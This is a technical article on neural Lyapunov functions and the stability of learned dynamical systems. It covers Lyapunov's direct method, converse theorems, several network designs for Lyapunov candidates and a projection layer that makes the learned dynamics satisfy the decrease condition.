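# Neural Lyapunov functions and LaSalle's invariance principle in learned dynamical systems

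## Learned dynamics, stability and Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function is a scalar function of the state of a dynamical system that falls along every trajectory, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced them in 1892 to prove, without solving a system's equations, that the system settles down. A neural Lyapunov function is one represented by a neural network. Researchers use these networks to check that models of motion learned from data are stable, or to force them to be. LaSalle's invariance principle, a later refinement, covers cases where the function stops falling at some states.

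### Learning a vector field from data

The state x of a system is a list of n numbers that determines what happens next. For a pendulum, these numbers are the angle and the angular velocity. A vector field f gives the rate of change of x at each state. If f is reasonably smooth, the equation dx/dt = f(x) determines the whole trajectory from any starting point.

When f is unknown, a neural network f̂ can approximate it. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) gave this idea its usual form, in which the network outputs the derivative and a standard numerical solver turns the derivative into a trajectory. Training needs the gradient of a loss through the solver. Chen and colleagues compute it with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards in time, so memory use does not grow with the number of solver steps.

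There are two common ways to fit f̂. One matches velocities by minimising the squared difference between f(x) and f̂(x) over a set of states. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, trained their pendulum models this way, on pairs of states and velocities from a simulator. The other matches trajectories by running the solver from an observed starting state and minimising the squared distance between the predicted and observed states. Velocity fitting takes little computation because it doesn't run the solver. Trajectory fitting needs no velocity data, but every gradient step has to pass through the whole rollout, which is the sequence of solver steps.

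Both can go wrong in the same way. Take a system with one variable, dx/dt = −0.01x, whose state creeps towards zero, and suppose the fit comes out as dx/dt = +0.01x. Between −1 and 1 the two velocities differ by at most 0.02. If the model also has to fit a second variable with velocities around 1, a squared-error loss will barely register the slip. Matching trajectories over one time unit hardly does better, since two runs from x = 1 are by then only 0.02 apart. The trouble comes later:

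| Time | True state | Learned state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 1.010 |
| 10 | 0.905 | 1.105 |
| 100 | 0.368 | 2.718 |
| 500 | 0.0067 | 148 |
| 1000 | 0.000045 | 22,026 |

Grönwall's inequality bounds the gap between the two trajectories. If the velocity error never exceeds ε, and L is the Lipschitz constant of f̂ (the largest factor by which f̂ magnifies the distance between two states), then after time t the trajectories are at most (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1) apart. This bound grows exponentially with t, so a small ε doesn't guarantee a small gap over a long run. L also doesn't distinguish stable models from unstable ones, because it doesn't depend on the sign of f̂. For example, −0.01x and +0.01x have the same Lipschitz constant, although only the first is stable.

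Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026), in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, found a similar mismatch in the two-body problem, in which one body orbits another that stays fixed. They trained one network on two-step pieces of trajectory and another of the same kind on five-step pieces, then tested both on runs of 10,000 steps. The two-step model's velocity error was smaller by about three millionths, but its trajectory loss was 4.9 × 10¹⁵, compared with 0.017 for the five-step model.

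So longer training rollouts help, but they become impractical for something like a climate model. Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, explain part of the benefit by expanding the error after two solver steps. The expansion includes an acceleration error that plain velocity fitting leaves out, and they propose penalising it directly. This is useful but doesn't guarantee stability. In the one-dimensional example, the model still diverges even though the acceleration error is exactly zero, because both fields give an acceleration of 0.0001x. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, point out that in general nothing ensures that a model inherits the stability of the system behind its data.

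### Stability, attraction and the region of attraction

An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so the system stays there. A change of coordinates can always move it to the origin, so we assume from here on that it is at the origin. An invariant set is a set of states that no trajectory leaves after starting inside it. The simplest example is a single equilibrium. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (2020) gives larger examples, including limit cycles (isolated closed orbits), tori and continuous sets of equilibria.

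Informal talk of "stability" runs together two properties:

- The origin is stable if trajectories that start close stay close. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε at all later times.
- The origin is attractive if every trajectory from some neighbourhood of it converges to it.

*Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) points out that neither stability nor attractivity implies the other. A frictionless pendulum that starts near its rest position keeps swinging with a small amplitude, so the rest position is stable but not attractive. The origin can also be attractive but not stable, as in a flow where trajectories that start arbitrarily close to it travel around a loop of fixed size before returning.

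Asymptotic stability means both properties together. Exponential stability also requires that |x(t)| ≤ m|x(0)|e^(−βt) for some positive constants m and β. For the system dx/dt = −x³, the origin is asymptotically stable but not exponentially stable. The solution x(0)/√(1 + 2x(0)²t) goes to zero only about as fast as 1/√t, so no exponential bound can hold.

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states whose trajectories converge to the equilibrium. If it is the whole space, the stability is global, but often it is smaller. For dx/dt = −x + x³, the origin attracts every state strictly between −1 and 1, the points ±1 are themselves equilibria, and any state beyond them diverges to infinity. A model of this system that converged to the origin from everywhere would be stable, but it would be wrong for every starting state outside that interval.

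### Lyapunov's direct method

The method starts from a Lyapunov candidate: a continuously differentiable function V that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. By the chain rule, its rate of change along a trajectory is

dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x).

The method is practical because the right-hand side contains the vector field but no solution of the equation, so one can evaluate it state by state. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) gives the standard theorem, which covers three levels of stability. If dV/dt ≤ 0 around the origin, the origin is stable. If dV/dt < 0 at every nearby state except the origin, it is asymptotically stable. If dV/dt < 0 at every state except the origin and V grows without bound as |x| does, it is globally asymptotically stable.

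The proof of the first grade starts with a small sphere around the origin. Let c be the lowest value of V on that sphere. Since V is continuous and zero at the origin, it is below c on some smaller ball. A trajectory that starts in that ball cannot cross the sphere, because V would have to rise to at least c, and V never increases along a trajectory. The growth condition in the third grade prevents trajectories from drifting to infinity while V keeps falling, which could happen if V levelled off far from the origin.

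The same reasoning gives estimates of the region of attraction. Any bounded set of the form V(x) < c on which dV/dt is negative away from the origin lies inside the region. For dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², the derivative is −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1. In this example the set V < 1 is the exact region of attraction, but the estimate is usually smaller than the true region.

A stronger decrease condition gives a rate as well. Suppose that for some α > 0

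dV/dt ≤ −αV, with c₁|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂|x|²

for positive constants c₁ and c₂. Multiply V by e^(αt) and differentiate. The result is e^(αt)(dV/dt + αV), which is at most zero, so e^(αt)V never rises above its initial value. Hence V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))e^(−αt). Now apply the lower bound on the left and the upper bound on the right:

c₁|x(t)|² ≤ c₂|x(0)|²e^(−αt), and so |x(t)| ≤ √(c₂/c₁) |x(0)| e^(−αt/2).

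That is exponential stability, and it is global if the conditions hold everywhere. Manek and Kolter base their guarantee on this proof. Their printed bound omits the square root on the ratio of the constants, which makes it looser but still true. They also describe the condition as equivalent to global asymptotic stability, which is wrong. The system dx/dt = −x³ is globally asymptotically stable, but no V can meet the condition for it, because the proof would then give an exponential rate that the system does not have. Their method only needs the condition to imply stability, which it does.

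In the opening example, V = x² gives dV/dt = −0.02V for the true system and dV/dt = +0.02V for the learned one. The two vector fields have the same Lipschitz constant and nearly equal velocities, but checking the decrease condition at any one nonzero state is enough to distinguish them.

### The linear case

For a linear system dx/dt = Ax, the natural candidate is a quadratic form V = x′Px, where P is symmetric and positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive) and the prime denotes the transpose. Its derivative is x′(A′P + PA)x, so the task is to find a P for which A′P + PA = −Q, where Q is also symmetric and positive definite. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, credits Lyapunov with the result that, for any such Q, a suitable P exists if and only if the origin is asymptotically stable. Given A and Q, finding P means solving a set of linear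 equations.

Consider a damped spring with position x₁ and velocity x₂, so that dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂. The obvious candidate is the energy, ½(x₁² + x₂²), whose derivative is −x₂². This is zero whenever the velocity is zero, including at full stretch, so the direct method yields stability and no more. LaSalle's principle can close that gap; so can a better V. Setting Q to the identity matrix and solving gives

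V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², with dV/dt = −(x₁² + x₂²).

With the cross term x₁x₂, the Lyapunov function strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium. The eigenvalues of P are about 0.69 and 1.81, which serve as c₁ and c₂, and α is 1/1.81, or about 0.55. This guarantees that |x(t)| ≤ 1.62|x(0)|e^(−0.28t). The spring's actual decay rate is 0.5, so the bound is valid but conservative, as Lyapunov bounds often are.

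Even for a linear model, learning stable dynamics and a Lyapunov function at the same time is a non-convex problem. Manek and Kolter note that the matrix inequality A′P + PA + αP ≤ 0 is a convex constraint on A when P is fixed, and on P when A is fixed, but not on the two together.

### What converse theorems guarantee

For ordinary differential equations, every asymptotically stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function. Kellett credits the decisive results to José Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil, who showed in the 1950s that a uniformly globally asymptotically stable origin of a continuous vector field has an infinitely differentiable Lyapunov function. Failing to find a Lyapunov function therefore does not prove that none exists.

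The converse theorems prove that a Lyapunov function exists but do not give a practical way to find one. Massera's construction defines V(x) as the integral, over all future time, of a suitably chosen function of the distance between the trajectory from x and the origin. For dx/dt = −0.01x and the squared distance, the integral is 50x², which is a valid Lyapunov function. But computing it required solving the equation, which the direct method was meant to avoid. Kellett compares the situation to Shannon's theorem in information theory, which proves that good codes exist but does not provide one.

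A simple nonlinear system can be globally asymptotically stable without having a polynomial Lyapunov function. One example is dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y, which V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves globally asymptotically stable. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) rules out ratios of polynomials too. The obstacle is that x can grow by a large factor before it shrinks. When y starts at 10, for example, x grows about 810-fold.

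Exponentially stable polynomial systems have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded sets, a result by Matthew Peet that *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) reports. Without exponential stability, such a function may not exist. In *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026) give a cubic system in two variables with integer coefficients that has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, even in a small neighbourhood of the origin. They checked the main result in the proof assistant Lean. In polar coordinates the system is dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5cos 2θ), dθ/dt = r². The radius grows at some angles and shrinks at others, with a net decrease over each turn. A Lyapunov function must depend on the angle in a way that offsets this variation, which is too large for a positive polynomial to offset but is offset by the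 function r²e^(−5 sin 2θ).

These examples are one reason to represent V with a neural network, which does not restrict the search to polynomials. Finding a suitable V can still be difficult. In *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026), a language model proposed the terms of a formula for V and an optimiser fitted the coefficients, with five minutes allowed per system. The method found functions that passed the paper's checks for 92 of 109 systems from the control literature, compared with 68 for the best competing method. It did so for 326 of 600 generated systems.

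### Two ways to use a neural Lyapunov function

So far, f has been given and the problem has been to find V. In a learned model f̂ is not given, so Manek and Kolter choose the shape of V first and alter f̂ wherever it violates the decrease condition. Their final network layer projects each proposed velocity onto the set of velocities that satisfy the condition, and they train the networks for V and f̂ together. This makes stability a property of the architecture, meant to hold even with random weights before training, so the model's stability is not evidence that the real system is stable.

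The other route is to leave the dynamics unchanged, train a network V, usually with a penalty on sampled states where the decrease condition fails, and then verify the result. Verification is necessary because training uses finitely many samples, while the condition has to hold at every state in a continuous domain, as *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) stresses. Verification can fail or run out of time, and Harting and colleagues observe that it tends to certify a smaller region than the one indicated by V. But of the two routes, only this one applies when f is already fixed, as with a known physical system under an existing controller.

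## Building a neural network that can serve as a Lyapunov function

An ordinary neural network with a single output is seldom a Lyapunov candidate, because its value at the target need not be zero and can be lower elsewhere. Training can penalise these failures, but only at sampled states. The designs in this section build some of the required properties into the formula for V, so that they hold for any weights. None of them guarantees that V decreases along trajectories, because that also depends on the vector field.

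### What a candidate needs

As described in the previous section, a global candidate V must be zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, grow without bound, and be continuously differentiable. A network design should also ensure that the gradient ∇V is zero only at the origin.

If V is zero at other states too, a falling V no longer means that the state approaches the origin. For dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = x₂, the function V = x₁² falls wherever x₁ is not zero, while x₂ grows exponentially. The energy of a pendulum has a similar defect if the angle counts full turns, because it takes its lowest value at every whole turn. Luu and Jost (2025), in *Strong Lyapunov functions for rough systems*, use a function of this kind for a damped pendulum and note that it does not grow with the angle. (When the target is itself a whole set of states, V should vanish on that set. A later section covers this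 case.)

Without unbounded growth, V can keep falling while the state escapes. Take V = x²/(1 + x²) + y² and the system

dx/dt = x(y² − 1), dy/dt = −y/(1 + x²).

Here dV/dt = −2(x² + y²)/(1 + x²)², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But from the starting state (1, 2), x grows at least as fast as e^t and y never drops below √2. V still falls from 4.5 towards a limit of at least 3 as x grows without bound, because its first term never exceeds 1.

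V should be differentiable because computing dV/dt = ∇V·f requires its gradient. A network of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), has creases where the gradient jumps. The decrease condition is undefined on these creases, and if a model uses ∇V to correct its velocities, the corrected velocities jump there too.

The last requirement is that ∇V be nonzero everywhere except at the origin. Where ∇V is zero, dV/dt is zero whatever the velocity, so no vector field can make V strictly decrease there. Manek and Kolter rule out local optima away from the origin, but ∇V is also zero at a saddle point. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye et al., 2026) gives the example V = x² + sin²(πx), which is smooth, unbounded and positive away from the origin, but has a local maximum near x = 0.56 and a local minimum near x = 0.90. A trajectory from that minimum to the origin would have to raise V from about 0.91 to about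 1.28.

### Convex networks

A convex function with its minimum at the origin can't have a false minimum, so Manek and Kolter start from an input-convex neural network. It computes

z₁ = σ₀(W₀x + b₀), zᵢ₊₁ = σᵢ(Uᵢzᵢ + Wᵢx + bᵢ), g(x) = z_k.

The entries of each Uᵢ must be non-negative, and each activation σᵢ must be convex and non-decreasing. The matrices Wᵢ and biases bᵢ are unconstrained. Each layer's output is then convex in x, because a non-negative combination of convex functions is convex, and adding a linear function of x or applying a convex, non-decreasing function preserves convexity. These networks can approximate any convex function.

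The minimum of g can still lie anywhere. Removing the biases would fix it at the origin but would restrict g severely, and searching for the minimum during training would be expensive. Manek and Kolter instead set

V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε|x|²,

with a small ε > 0 and a smoothed ReLU: σ(t) is 0 for t ≤ 0, t²/(2d) for t between 0 and d, and t − d/2 above that. The subtraction makes V zero at the origin. Where g(x) lies below g(0), σ returns zero and the term ε|x|² alone keeps V positive. The quadratic piece of σ removes the crease at t = 0. The usual smooth substitute for ReLU, softplus, will not do here, because it is not zero at t = 0.

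This V meets all four requirements. Convexity and the ε term give ∇V·x ≥ 2ε|x|², so the gradient has length at least 2ε|x| and vanishes only at the origin. If L is the Lipschitz constant of g, then V also lies between ε|x|² and (ε + L²/(2d))|x|², the two quadratic bounds required to prove exponential stability. Manek and Kolter also state a constant upper bound on the length of the gradient. That bound is wrong far from the origin because it omits the quadratic term's contribution of 2ε|x|, but the gradient is still bounded on any bounded region.

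The price is that many stable systems have no convex Lyapunov function. For a convex V with V(0) = 0, the inequality ∇V(x)·x ≥ V(x) > 0 holds at every x other than the origin. So V rises whenever the state moves directly away from the origin, even for an instant. A stable system can do that. Let

s = x₂ − 6x₁ − 3x₁² and W = ½(x₁² + s²),

and let the state follow dx/dt = −∇W. Then dW/dt = −|∇W|², and ∇W is zero only at the origin, so the origin is globally asymptotically stable. The low values of W lie along a curved valley, the parabola s = 0, which leaves the origin, turns and comes back up on the other side. At the state (−5/3, −5/6) the velocity is also (−5/3, −5/6), pointing straight away from the origin. The state has to go around the bend to get home, and no convex V falls along that route. Jongeneel (2026), in *On global Lyapunov functions being Morse*, cites another planar example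 from earlier work.

### Warping the input of a convex network

For such cases Manek and Kolter offer an optional extension, which first passes x through a continuously differentiable invertible map F:

V(x) = σ(g(F(x)) − g(F(0))) + ε|x|².

The paper argues that V has only one minimum because the sets on which a convex function stays below a given level are convex, and an invertible map turns them into connected regions. A second minimum would create a separate region, so there is none. This is correct for g(F(x)), but V also contains ε|x|², which F does not warp, and the sum of two functions with one minimum each can have more than one.

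To see when this happens, let W(x) = σ(g(F(x)) − g(F(0))) be the warped part. Suppose that at some x other than the origin, the gradient of W is −cx with c > 0, so W decreases in the direction away from the origin. The gradient of ε|x|² is 2εx, so if ε = c/2, the two gradients cancel and V has a critical point at x.

The curved valley above is an instance. The map F(x) = (x₁, s) is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and with g(z) = ½|z|² the warped part is W, apart from the smoothing. At (−5/3, −5/6) the gradient of W is −x, so c = 1. Setting ε = ½ gives

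V = ½(x₁² + s²) + ½(x₁² + x₂²),

which has a false minimum at that state with V ≈ 3.47. A saddle point at (−4/3, −4/3), where V ≈ 3.56, separates it from the origin. For d below 1, the smoothed ReLU subtracts the same constant from V at both points and changes nothing else there. This W produces false critical points for every ε from ¼ to 1.

Choosing a small ε does not rule out false minima, because the scale of g is learned. In this example, multiplying W by 0.02 lowers the value of ε that causes trouble to 0.01. A smaller ε can also guarantee a false minimum. If the minimum of g is not at F(0), there is a region where σ returns zero and V is just ε|x|². Suppose this region is shaped like a hook whose far end curls back towards the origin. V then decreases towards the tip of the hook, but beyond the tip the σ term starts to increase. If ε is small enough, this increase outweighs the decrease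 in ε|x|², and the state is trapped near the tip.

These examples contradict Manek and Kolter's theorem that the warped version is globally exponentially stable for any bounded weights. Their formula for correcting a velocity divides by |∇V|², so the model is undefined at a false critical point. Warping the quadratic term as well, using ε|F(x) − F(0)|², fixes this. V is then a strongly convex function h of F(x), with its minimum at F(0), and the chain rule gives ∇V(x) = J(x)′∇h(F(x)), where J is the Jacobian of F (its matrix of partial derivatives). If J is invertible everywhere, ∇V is zero only at the origin.

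Boetius, Abdelnaby and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Robot Motions on Manifolds*, use the warped design for robot motions whose states include orientations. Their map is F(x) = (H(x), x), where H is any smooth network. They call it invertible because the output contains a copy of x, and conclude that the gradient of V never vanishes away from the target. But F maps into a larger space, where its image is a curved surface. A convex set can intersect such a surface in several separate pieces, each with its own minimum of V.

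The design allows almost any shape. The function C(h, x) = h is linear, so it is convex, and applying it to F(x) gives H(x). V is then σ(H(x) − H(0)) + ε|x|² in ordinary coordinates, with no restriction on H. If H(x) = sin²(πx) and ε = 1, the result is Zhong and colleagues' example with its false minimum, apart from the smoothing.

### Lyapunov-Net

If the convex function adds so little in that case, one might drop it. Gaby, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Lyapunov-Net*, do so and define

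V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + a|x|,

where φ is an arbitrary network and a is a small positive constant. Since V(x) ≥ a|x|, V is positive away from the origin and grows without bound, whatever the weights.

This simplifies training for a known vector field. Earlier methods used a generic network for V and needed separate penalties for a nonzero V(0), negative values of V and violations of the decrease condition, with weights to balance them. Gaby and colleagues need only one penalty, the average of the squared positive part of ∇V·f + γ|x| over sampled states, for a chosen γ > 0. On a synthetic system with 30 variables, training reached the chosen tolerance in 15 iterations, which took 2.5 seconds on a desktop computer.

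The absolute value puts a crease wherever φ(x) = φ(0), and |x| has a sharp point at the origin. Gaby and colleagues suggest smoother variants, and Akhtar and Barreau (2026), in *Learning Neural Maximal Lyapunov Functions on SO(n)*, use one for rotating bodies. In ordinary coordinates it reads

V(x) = |ψ(x) − ψ(0)|² + a|x|²,

where ψ has several outputs. This version is continuously differentiable if ψ is.

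Neither version excludes false critical points, because the network can create a local minimum almost anywhere. Zhong and colleagues demonstrated this by training several architectures to reproduce four functions on a square. One function had a single minimum, and all the architectures fitted it about equally well. Lyapunov-Net also fitted the other three, which each had several minima, without difficulty.

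False critical points matter more when the formula itself is supposed to guarantee stability, because nobody checks the decrease condition afterwards and the guarantee is incomplete. When the vector field is fixed and someone verifies the condition at every state, the check fails at any false critical point, so the problem is detected.

### The squared norm of an invertible network

The repaired version of the warped design suggests a simpler one. If F is flexible enough, the convex function can be the plain squared norm:

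V(x) = |Ψ(x)|², with Ψ(0) = 0,

where Ψ maps the n-dimensional state space onto itself. The gradient is 2J(x)′Ψ(x). When the Jacobian J is invertible, this is zero only where Ψ(x) is zero, which is the origin. V also grows without bound, because the continuous inverse of Ψ maps every bounded ball back to a bounded set.

Mapping into a space of the same dimension is essential. Gaby and colleagues describe an earlier squared-norm design that allows wider layers. It requires weight matrices of full column rank, no biases, and activations that are zero only at zero. These restrictions secure positivity and no more. For example,

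V(x) = (2 tanh x − tanh 10x)² + 0.01 tanh² 10x

satisfies them, but has a false minimum near x = 0.55.

There are two main ways to build Ψ. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, construct a bi-Lipschitz network G, which satisfies

μ|x − x′| ≤ |G(x) − G(x′)| ≤ ν|x − x′|

for all pairs of states x and x′ and for chosen constants 0 < μ ≤ ν. Each nonlinear layer adds a multiple of its input to the output of a small network, whose weights are parameterised so that the layer keeps its own lower and upper bounds. Orthogonal layers, which only rotate, reflect and shift, sit between them. The bounds of the whole network are the products of the bounds of the layers.

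Their PLNet is ½|G(x)|² plus a constant. Its name comes from the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality,

½|∇V|² ≥ μ²(V − min V),

which follows in one line: the Jacobian of G shrinks no vector by more than a factor μ, so |∇V| ≥ μ|G(x)|. The gradient is therefore large wherever V is well above its minimum. Cheng, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *Learning Stable and Passive Neural Differential Equations*, use a PLNet as the Lyapunov function of a learned model, and point out that its level sets need not be convex.

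Subtracting G(0) inside the norm puts the minimum at the origin, and V then lies between ½μ²|x|² and ½ν²|x|². Inserting these bounds into the exponential-stability proof gives

|x(t)| ≤ (ν/μ)|x(0)|e^(−αt/2).

Wang and colleagues call the ratio ν/μ the distortion. It measures how much G can bend space, and here it also limits how far a trajectory can stray before converging.

The PLNet paper compared network designs on the Rosenbrock function, (x − 1)²/200 + ½(y − x²)², a standard test case with one minimum in a curved valley. The input-convex network fitted it poorly because its sublevel sets must be convex. An unrestricted network had a small error but many false minima along the valley. PLNet followed the valley and kept a single minimum.

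PolarNet, the design of Zhong and colleagues, uses affine coupling layers instead. Each layer splits its input into two parts, y and z, leaves y unchanged, and replaces z with e^(p(y))·z + q(y), component by component, where p and q are ordinary networks. Subtracting q(y) and then dividing by e^(p(y)) inverts the layer. The next layer swaps the roles of y and z. Leaving the biases out of q and using tanh activations ensures that the origin maps to itself. The map F(x) = (x₁, x₂ − 6x₁ − 3x₁²) from the curved valley has the form of one such layer, except that its q is a polynomial instead of a tanh network.

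The proof that PolarNet has only one critical point relies on the claim that an invertible Ψ has no critical points, which is not true in general. For example, Ψ(x) = (x − 1)³ + 1 is smooth and invertible with Ψ(0) = 0, but its slope is zero at x = 1, so |Ψ|² has a second critical point there. The conclusion still holds for PolarNet because the Jacobians of its affine coupling layers are always invertible.

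Zhong and colleagues also tested the effect of false minima by using a published method to train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V on a two-dimensional system. With the method's original network, V developed several minima. The controller steered states down V, but many of the 36 simulated trajectories never reached the origin. Once a state is at a false minimum, the training loss has little to correct. When they replaced the network with PolarNet and kept the other settings unchanged, the controller stabilised the whole square. They designed the system to bring out this failure, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't establish that it is common.

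### Stable systems that these designs exclude

Global quadratic bounds on V exclude some systems. If c₁|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂|x|² everywhere and V never rises, a trajectory's distance from the origin can never exceed √(c₂/c₁) times its starting value. The previous section's example of a system with no polynomial Lyapunov function, dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y, exceeds this limit for any choice of c₁ and c₂, because its x-coordinate can grow by an arbitrarily large factor when y starts high enough. So neither Manek and Kolter's V nor a PLNet can be a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane.

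The squared norm of an invertible map can represent the known Lyapunov function log(1 + x²) + y² if the map has no fixed Lipschitz bounds. This function is the squared norm of the map that sends (x, y) to (±√log(1 + x²), y), where the sign matches that of x. The map is smooth and has a smooth inverse, but it stretches x less and less as |x| grows, so it has no positive lower Lipschitz bound μ.

A deeper restriction is that V always looks like a quadratic bowl near the origin. This is because the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of |Ψ|² at the origin is 2J′J, which is positive definite when J is invertible. Mathematicians call a function Morse if its Hessian is invertible at every critical point, and Jongeneel calls a Lyapunov function with this quadratic shape a Morse Lyapunov function.

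Most equilibria of practical interest allow one. An equilibrium is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of its linearisation (the Jacobian of f there) has a real part of zero. Jongeneel proves that every globally asymptotically stable hyperbolic equilibrium has a smooth Morse Lyapunov function. The proof joins two functions. Near the origin, the linearisation supplies a quadratic Lyapunov function Q. On the whole space, a converse theorem supplies a smooth one, U, whose shape at the origin is unknown. The combined function is

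(1 − β)κQ + βU,

where β rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as U increases through a narrow band, and κ is a small constant. Inside the band, the changing weight β adds (U − κQ) times the rate of change of β to the derivative. A small κ makes the first factor positive. The second is at most zero, because β rises with U and U falls along trajectories. So the combined function still decreases.

Without hyperbolicity this can fail. Jongeneel's counterexample, with one constant set to ¼, is

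dx₁/dt = x₂ − ¼x₁³, dx₂/dt = −x₁³ − x₂³.

The function V = ¼x₁⁴ + ½x₂² has derivative −¼x₁⁶ − x₂⁴ along the system's trajectories, so the origin is globally asymptotically stable. V is not Morse because its second derivative in x₁ is zero at the origin.

Suppose some other Lyapunov function V had a positive definite Hessian at the origin, with entries a and b in its first row. Close to the origin the cubic terms are negligible, and the system is nearly dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = 0. The leading part of dV/dt is then ax₁x₂ + bx₂², with a > 0. This is positive when x₂ = 1 and x₁ > |b|/a, and it stays positive as that state is scaled towards the origin. V therefore increases at states arbitrarily close to the origin, which contradicts its being a Lyapunov function. For example, the derivative of V = x₁² + x₂² at (0.1, 0.1) is about +0.02.

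Zhong and colleagues require an invertible Hessian for their representation theorem. They call this a mild condition because an arbitrarily small change to V can make the Hessian invertible. But the changed function may no longer decrease along trajectories. Adding ηx₁² to the valid V above makes the Hessian positive definite for any η > 0, but it also adds about 2ηx₁x₂ to the derivative. Near the origin, this term outweighs the higher-order terms wherever x₁ and x₂ have the same sign.

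Jongeneel (2026), in *Learning Morse Lyapunov functions through invertible neural networks*, strengthens the obstruction. For this system, no continuous V that lies between a₁|x|^p and a₂|x|^p near the origin can be a Lyapunov function, for any power p and positive constants a₁ and a₂. A trajectory starting at (0, δ) is close to (δt, δ) after time t if δ is small enough, so its distance from the origin can grow by any chosen factor before the cubic terms pull it back. The result also rules out Lyapunov-Net with Lipschitz φ, which lies between two multiples of |x| near the origin, and its squared version, which lies between two multiples of |x|². So none of the constructions in this section can certify this equilibrium all the way down to the origin.

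Some non-hyperbolic equilibria are unaffected. For example, x² is a Morse Lyapunov function for dx/dt = −x³. In general, a Morse Lyapunov function can exist only if the part of the linearisation with purely imaginary or zero eigenvalues is diagonalisable over the complex numbers. Jongeneel leaves open which further conditions would be sufficient.

### Approximating V together with its gradient

A class of networks may contain no valid Lyapunov function even if it can approximate one arbitrarily closely. The decrease condition involves ∇V, and two functions can have nearly equal values but very different slopes. Jongeneel's example is the ripple ε sin(x/ε²). Its height is at most ε, but its slope reaches 1/ε, which grows as ε shrinks.

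For dx/dt = −x and V = x², adding this ripple with ε = 0.01 changes V by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 100 in either direction. Every interval of length 0.001 between 0 and 49 therefore contains states where the altered function increases along trajectories.

This undermines the claim that PolarNet can accurately model a Lyapunov function for any asymptotically stable equilibrium. Zhong and colleagues rely on a theorem that coupling networks can approximate smooth invertible maps, but Jongeneel points out that the theorem guarantees a close approximation only of the map's values, not of its derivatives. The claim may still be true for hyperbolic equilibria, but this theorem does not prove it.

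Gaby and colleagues prove that Lyapunov-Nets can approximate a broad class of functions together with their first derivatives, except inside a small ball around the origin. The exception comes from the absolute value, because the proof guarantees that φ(x) exceeds φ(0) only outside the ball. A V obtained this way shows that trajectories end up near the target but does not show that they converge to it.

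The paper also proves that a finite grid of training points is enough to guarantee the decrease condition outside the ball, but the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. With a ball of radius 0.1 and a relative spacing of 0.1, the formula gives about 10⁵⁸ points for 30 variables. The 30-variable experiment used 400,000 random points, so the theorem does not cover it.

Akhtar and Barreau prove a similar approximation result for their squared version, provided that the system has a quadratic Lyapunov function near the equilibrium. Such locally quadratic functions pose another difficulty near the origin. A fixed error in ∇V can change dV/dt by an amount proportional to |x|, but the decrease shrinks like |x|², so the error can exceed the decrease close to the origin.

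Jongeneel closes this gap for hyperbolic equilibria by approximating the map Ψ and its Jacobian instead of V. After a shift, the approximate map and the true one agree at the origin. If their Jacobians differ by at most η, the maps differ by at most η|x|. The resulting error in dV/dt is proportional to η|x|², the same order as the decrease, so a small enough η keeps dV/dt negative right up to the origin. The networks in this theorem are chains of affine maps and neural ODE flows, where each flow sends a state to its position after one unit of time. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist for any bounded region in two or more dimensions, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

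In Jongeneel's experiments, the choice of architecture mattered even among invertible networks. On a simple spiral system, PLNet and the neural ODE design behaved similarly, but PLNet trained faster. On a linear system that Jongeneel had distorted with a strong twist, the neural ODE design performed well over 30 runs, while PLNet, coupling layers and an unrestricted network had difficulty converging. PLNet's result depended on the distortion ν/μ, which the user must set before training. A lower value narrows the search and may speed up convergence, but too low a value excludes the functions that would work.

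## Projecting the learned dynamics so that the Lyapunov function decreases

The designs in the previous section fix the shape of V but do not restrict velocities. To make V decrease, Manek and Kolter add a final projection layer to the nominal model f̂. At each state x, this layer replaces f̂(x) with the nearest velocity for which V satisfies the decrease condition.

### The nearest admissible velocity

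At a fixed state x, V(x) is a number and ∇V(x) is a vector, so the decrease condition

∇V(x)·v ≤ −αV(x)

is a single linear inequality in the velocity v. The velocities that satisfy it form a half-space, whose flat boundary is perpendicular to ∇V(x). Each state has its own half-space.

If f̂(x) lies in the half-space, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest admissible velocity lies straight across the boundary, so it has the form f̂ − λ∇V for some λ > 0. It sits exactly on the boundary, which gives

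∇V·f̂ − λ|∇V|² = −αV, and so λ = (∇V·f̂ + αV)/|∇V|².

A ReLU combines the two cases, because ∇V·f̂ + αV is positive exactly when the nominal velocity breaks the condition:

f = f̂ − ∇V · ReLU(∇V·f̂ + αV)/|∇V|².

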